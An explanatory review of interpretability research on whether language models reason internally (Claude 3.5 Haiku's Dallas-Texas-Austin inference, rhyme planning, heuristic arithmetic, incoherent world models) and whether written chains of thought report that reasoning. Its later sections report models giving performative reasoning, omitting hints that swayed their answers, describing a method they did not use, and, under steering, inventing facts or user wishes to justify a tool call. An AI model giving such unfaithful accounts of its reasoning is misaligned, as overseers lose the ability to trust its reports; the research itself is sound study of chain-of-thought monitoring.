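Othello-GPT and the addition network each learned one narrow task, whereas Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million features, many of which each respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers labelled the features by looking at the texts that activate them, and drew a graph of which features influence which. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested its predictions by changing the corresponding activity in Claude.

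One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Claude answered "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, Claude worked out that the state is Texas and then retrieved its capital. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The other route was a stored link directly from Dallas to Austin.

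| Change inside the model | What followed |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Texas features stayed active, but the answer was no longer a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California ones | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from a similar question about Oakland. The replacement is the most informative test because a model that relied only on a stored link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't be expected to answer "Sacramento". Claude used an intermediate result that it hadn't written down, and the same later step still worked when that result changed. This fits the definition of hidden cognition, although each step only retrieves a fact.

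### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

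When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model could end with "habit" instead, and it chose different words before the rhyme to fit. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly sampled poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, making the change at any other token had no effect. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the plan.

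In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if the activations that predict a later word also cause the model to write it (forward planning) and shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning). Prediction alone isn't enough, because a probe could predict many later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model has nothing to plan.

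They found both in a simple task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. In Alibaba's open model Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and removing them made "an" less likely. Smaller versions mostly wrote "a", but some improved when the researchers strengthened the same features. Similarly, models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

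In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. To steer a model towards a rhyme, they averaged the activations at the end of lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the steering changed the middle of the line as well as its last word.

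Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line prepares for the rhyme. They deleted the opening line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in that word again. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. In a separate test with questions, steering towards a different answer changed the choice between "a" and "an" in every model. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal and present even in models with 1 billion weights.

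Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in couplets. Steering the larger Qwen-3 models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it did not make that rhyme easier to reach. Near the end of a line, these models usually retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the previous line. Editing that sound will therefore change the rhyme even if the model never planned the line. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, because Hanna and Ameisen kept the opening line, which could still supply a rhyme, while Maar and colleagues removed it.

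Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give the clearest example of a probe that finds information in a model without showing that the model uses it. They tested models from three families, and in the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme.

| Model | New rhyme after changing the line break (best layer) |
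|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | Close to 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Close to 0% |

The Qwen and Llama models had information about the rhyme at the line break but took the rhyme from the last word of the opening line. In Gemma-3-27B, influence over the rhyme moved from that word to the line break at around layer 30. Changing five attention heads reproduced about 90% of the effect. The figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of poems, but the difference between the models is large.

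Together, these studies are good evidence that some models prepare for a word before they write it. The evidence that all models do so is weaker, particularly over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training may do little to encourage planning because it supplies the correct earlier words, as it did in Bachmann and Nagarajan's map task.

### Sums from rules of thumb

Large language models don't necessarily add as the small network does. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two routes working in parallel. One estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. The other uses a stored fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. (Asked how it did this, the model described carrying the one.)

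The stored fact about 6 and 9 also appeared in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It can get 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. The model can therefore apply this narrow rule in contexts that don't look like a sum.

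In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that narrow rules account for most of the arithmetic in several open models. They first used causal interventions to find the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic, then examined individual neurons there. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and raised the probability of the answers that fit it. Suppose a model has to calculate 226 − 68. One neuron might raise the probability of every answer between 150 and 180, another might do so for every answer that ends in 8, and others for different groups that include 158. Their combined effect can make 158 the most probable answer without any single neuron having to compute it.

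Nikankin and colleagues checked this by switching off neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum. This reduced the model's accuracy on that sum more than switching off the same number of other important neurons did. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

That conclusion counts against the claim that correct sums show a model has learned the method taught in schools. It doesn't support pure recall either, because a combination of rules can give the right answer to a sum the model has never seen. By the definition used here, this is a limited case of reasoning, because the model combines partial results but may succeed only with numbers in the ranges its rules cover, while carrying works for numbers of any length. Testing a model without written steps on numbers longer than its neurons' ranges cover would show how much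 this difference matters.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A model can also predict well without a consistent representation of what produced its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always chose legal turns, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current location from their activations. These results met the tests that researchers commonly used to judge whether a model had learned a map.

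Vafa and colleagues added two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same junction and the taxis have the same destination, the model should allow the same directions from there. If two routes lead to different junctions, the model should distinguish them whenever the possible directions differ. The models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted the models' directions, it included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others. Models trained on efficient routes also performed badly when forced to make detours.

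The training data made a large difference. Models trained on random journeys had more coherent maps than those trained on efficient routes, probably because random journeys cover more of the unusual turns. Likewise, an Othello model trained on random games did much better on these tests than one trained on championship games. The failures show that legal moves and a successful probe are not enough to establish that a model has a coherent map, but they don't show that transformers can't learn one.

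In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues applied a similar idea to physics. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. Newton's law of gravity explains such orbits with a force proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force. If it had already been using something like Newton's law, this should have been easy. Instead, its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them were not Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

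Kepler predicted the planets' positions before Newton was born, without knowing the force acting on them. The model likewise did not need to learn the force law for its original task, which is a good reason not to call it broken. But the result limits Sutskever's argument that a good predictor must understand the reality behind its data, because the model predicted well using something less general than the law. This model was trained only on orbits, and a language model trained on physics textbooks might do better.

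### Recall, heuristics and algorithms in one model

These findings are compatible because a model can use more than one method. Claude 3.5 Haiku linked Dallas to Austin both directly and through Texas. It added 36 and 59 by combining a memorised fact about final digits with a rough estimate. Midway through training, the small addition network contained both memorised sums and the beginnings of a general method.

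Millière and Buckner describe two more cases. In one, a transformer learned to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, such as "a = 5, b = a, c = b". It first relied on shallow shortcuts and later developed a mechanism that worked for any variables and values. In the other, language models have a general circuit for syllogisms, the kind of argument about flowers and roses that people often misjudge. Knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this circuit when the logical conclusion is hard to believe.

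This kind of competition could explain why a model follows a valid argument about made-up words but gets an argument of the same form about roses wrong. The mistake wouldn't show that the model lacks the general circuit, nor would success on the made-up words show that it always relies on that circuit. It makes more sense to ask which method a model uses for a particular task, and how often, than whether it reasons at all.

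### How much these methods explain

Researchers can explain nearly everything about a very small network or a little about a large one. Nanda and colleagues' formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the addition network's output scores, but that network has one layer and does one task. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. They also chose which examples to publish, so the two-step inference about Dallas shows that Claude makes such inferences but not how often.

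Some of the gaps come from the tools. Lindsey and colleagues' substitute model reproduces Claude's activity imperfectly, and it takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them. For instance, when Claude gives the opposite of "small" in French, a change in what the model attends to seems to be important, but their graphs can't show this change.

Interventions can also mislead. To make Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to insert features at six times their usual strength. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied some rhyme features by seven. Activity that strong may never occur in normal use, so an effect on the output shows what the model can be made to do, not necessarily what it usually does. Ma and Rui note that this may be true of their own result, since Gemma-3-27B might use the rhyme at the line break only when someone has put it there.

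A stronger test would use randomly chosen problems, edits of normal strength and predictions made in advance. The tables of made-up symbols described earlier would suit this test. The chains would need to be short, only three or four lookups, because the model would have to answer without writing out its steps.

Researchers would run the model on 1,000 new chains and search its activations for the result of an early lookup. They would then replace that result with another symbol, using activations from a different chain, and predict the new final answer from the table. In these tables a changed result always leads to a different answer, so a model that switched to one of the other four symbols at random would match the prediction about 25% of the time. If it matched 90% of the time, it would be hard to deny that it was reasoning internally on this task. If a probe could read the intermediate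 symbol but changing it had no effect, the model would be getting its answers some other way. Researchers could also remove everything except the proposed mechanism, as Nanda and colleagues did, to see how much of the model's accuracy it explains.

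## Whether written reasoning reports the process behind the answer

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that chains of thought often differ from the hidden computations behind a model's predictions, despite the "impression of transparency" they give. So when a reasoning model follows a chain of lookups, searching its activations for the symbols it finds may still be useful, even though it usually writes them all down.

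A chain of thought is predicted text, like everything else the model writes. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so when that answer is right, it reinforces mistaken steps as much as correct ones. Pavel Izmailov, a member of Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that this training gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought, meaning ones that describe how they reach their answers.

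Written steps may be valid, may affect the answer, and may describe the computation that produced it, but none of these implies the others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, its steps were valid but described a method it hadn't used. If a model makes a mistake in a written step and copies the result into its answer, that invalid step has affected the answer.

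### Valid steps and irrelevant ones

It is hard to check pages of loosely worded reasoning, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used a task where a program could check every step. The group, which includes Kambhampati, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before the path, the models learned to write a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always explores next the square with the lowest value of

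f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The log records each square that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes exploring.

After training on 500,000 mazes, one model solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of its correct paths followed a completely valid log. In another experiment, the researchers tested a model on mazes that needed longer logs than any in its training. It solved 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest logs, and barely half of those correct paths had valid logs. One bad line among thousands of tokens makes a log invalid, which is a strict standard, but the results show that a model can reach a right answer after faulty steps.

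Valmeekam and colleagues then trained another model on the same mazes, but gave each maze the log from a different one.

| What the model learned to write before the path | New mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| The correct log | 79.9% |
| The log of an unrelated maze | 83.3% |

On a second type of maze, the model trained on unrelated logs did much better than the one trained on correct logs (89.1% against 56.2%). The researchers also varied the share of logs they swapped. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the tokens mean.

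The experiment compares models with different training, which can reach similar scores in different ways. It therefore doesn't show that the model trained on correct logs ignored what it wrote. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens don't need a meaning people can interpret, not that they never have one.

Irrelevant tokens might help because the model can work on the maze at those positions while it writes about something else. William Merrill and other researchers at New York University found in 2024 that rows of dots could sometimes replace a chain of thought. But dots can't carry intermediate results forward as written steps can, so they should help less with problems that need many sequential steps.

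The maze result therefore counts against treating the text as the reasoning, but it also counts against the view that the model doesn't reason. A model that solves 83% of new mazes after writing about unrelated ones must be working out the paths somewhere rather than recalling them.

### How much each step affects the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in ordinary chains of thought. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to its original final answer. They compared this with the probability after the unaltered step. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two differences:

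score = ½ × (|A − A′| + |B − B′|)

A is the probability after the original step and A′ is the probability after the altered step, both with the earlier steps intact. B and B′ are the same two probabilities when the earlier steps are altered.

Suppose a model works out a total and then checks it. Altering the check might lower the probability of the original answer only from 0.90 to 0.88, because the earlier working still supports that answer. If the earlier working is wrong, the same alteration might lower the probability from 0.40 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The first comparison alone would give 0.02, and the check would seem to have almost no effect on the answer.

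Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's chains of thought and had it answer again, its accuracy barely fell. Deleting high-scoring steps reduced its accuracy quickly.

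These percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless. The score depends on how the model answers immediately after a step, so it can undervalue an early step that matters only because later steps build on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "greedy" and can miss some causal routes. Deleting steps has a similar weakness, because the remaining steps may already contain the results of the deleted ones.

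Their retraining experiment is better evidence that some steps are unnecessary. They trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 chains of thought with half the steps removed. On new MATH problems, its average output fell from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. So the model could write the useful steps without first writing all the others.

On other tasks, written reasoning makes a large difference. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On hard questions about some of the more complex sentences, turning on written reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8%. This gain is difficult to explain if none of the written reasoning affected the answers, but it doesn't show that every step was necessary or that the text described Claude's method.

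### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it writes any steps, the steps can't be how it found that answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations so far. They also interrupted the model and made it answer, and asked another model whether the text so far gave an answer.

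On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start. The text reader could identify it only much later. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The table shows the average difference between how fast the probe and the text reader improved. A value near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

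| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

One of the easy questions asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. By contrast, on a question about the programming language Python, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

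Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of text "performative". The model could also be checking its answer, as a person who is fairly sure may still consider the alternatives. But any such checking rarely changed anything on MMLU. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut the number of tokens by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

Phrases that signal a change of mind seem to be related to what happens inside the model. Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations were about twice as common per step when the probe wasn't highly confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues didn't find a consistent link between the timing of these phrases and changes in the probe's prediction, so a "wait" in the text may not mark the moment when something changed inside the model.

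Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to use a tool, such as a search program. Before either model had written any reasoning tokens, a linear probe could predict its decision with an AUC above 0.90 on both sets of test questions.

That prediction alone doesn't prove that the model had decided. The prompt determines whether a suitable tool is available, and a probe could detect this in the activations before the model had used that information to choose. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore steered the models towards or away from using a tool. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. Steering in an unrelated direction reversed no decisions.

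In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available adjusted the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem but then justified setting the volume to 100. On one of the tests, two other models judged the responses and agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen use a tool. They judged that in 53 of these, Qwen had invented facts or user wishes to support the choice.

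This is good evidence that a model can write a justification for a choice that has another cause. It is weaker evidence that the choice came before the reasoning. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision. Qwen was also easier to steer when it wrote out its reasoning than when it didn't (62% against 29% in one test), which suggests that the text, or the extra time under steering, contributed to the result.

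### Influences that the text leaves out

Researchers can also test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, its written reasoning has left out something that probably influenced the answer.

Anthropic researchers published the best-known results of this kind in 2025. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young tested 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier choice.

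DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, but the score also depends on how researchers classify the responses. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought and argued that faithfulness isn't an objective property that a single number can capture. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. When Redwood used the older Claude 3 Opus to judge the text, the score was close to Anthropic's, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same text as much more faithful.

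All 30 models that Redwood Research tested were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a correct one. This may be partly because a model given a correct hint can find a sound argument for the answer, so it has less need to mention the hint. But the gap remained when the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help.

A chain of thought can leave out a hint without giving a false account. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a transformer does many computations in parallel, so any description in words has to be selective. In its experiments, a hint could also change the answer by changing the chain of thought, even when the text never mentioned the hint. The written steps then help produce the answer, but the text doesn't reveal why the model wrote those steps rather than others. *Unfaithful chain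 of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that unfaithful text is often not purely a justification after the fact.

The hints in these tests are also so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models difficult mathematics problems with clues to the answers. One clue was an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. Someone replied saying to add 4 to the solution, so the answer was 3 + 8 + 4 = 15.

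METR measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing any steps. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't work out the clue without writing steps, METR found only three in which the text may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown how to work it out. This is the best evidence that written steps become more informative when the model needs them. But METR had to prompt the models to use the clues, because they often ignored them, and it counted a response as faithful if it showed the working but misdescribed where the clue came from.

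### Working and explanation

Sébastien Bubeck takes the chain of thought behind OpenAI's unit distance proof largely at face value. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta Magazine. His view is more plausible for a long proof than for a recall question, because a model is unlikely to have the whole argument ready before it starts writing, and later steps depend on earlier ones. But outsiders can't check his view, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their latest models. Many of the tests above can therefore be run only on open models, which are often smaller. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative results from such models may not apply to the best current ones.

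Even a model that reasoned like a person might not report its reasoning faithfully, since people often explain their decisions after making them. Someone who has fallen in love with a flat may write a list of pros and cons that favours it, and sincerely believe that the list decided it. This doesn't show that they can't reason, but their list is a less trustworthy record of how they reached their answer than the working of someone multiplying two large numbers on paper, who needs the written digits to get the result.

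A chain of thought can be either kind of text. DeepSeek-R1's review of the options for "New World Order" resembles the list, while its answers to GPQA questions are more like the multiplication. Even when the written steps are needed to reach the answer, they leave a lot out. A mathematician's notes may contain every step of a proof without explaining why the mathematician thought of trying them, and a model's text can omit the same thing.

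### Unseen reasoning or none

An unfaithful chain of thought shows that something other than the written account influenced the answer, but that influence may not have been hidden cognition. DeepSeek-R1 may have remembered what "New World Order" meant, and a model that follows a hint may have copied a letter from the prompt. The maze model trained on unrelated logs, by contrast, had to find a new path that its log didn't contain. All three models wrote text that doesn't explain their answers, but only the maze model gives us good reason to think that it worked something out without writing it down.

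To distinguish these cases, researchers can give a model new problems and stop it from writing steps. If it only recalls or copies, it should do no better than guessing. If it reasons without writing, it should solve problems up to some number of steps, and replacing an unwritten intermediate result should change its answer accordingly, as happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku named Sacramento instead of Austin. Nobody has reported a comparable test on the maze models, so we don't know what method they use.

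Researchers could also test whether a model relies on its text or on an internal result when both are available. Suppose the model follows a chain of lookups in a new table of made-up symbols and correctly writes that the first lookup gives "zo". The researchers change this to "ka" and let the model continue. If its answer follows from "ka", it is relying on the text. If its answer follows from "zo", it may have kept the result internally, or it may have noticed the error and repeated the lookup.

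To tell which, they could remove the table's first entry from the model's view after the lookup, then change the activations that represent "zo". If the answer changed to match, the model would have been using an internal result that contradicted its text. METR's findings suggest that this should happen mostly on short chains, and that models should depend more on their written text as chains get longer.
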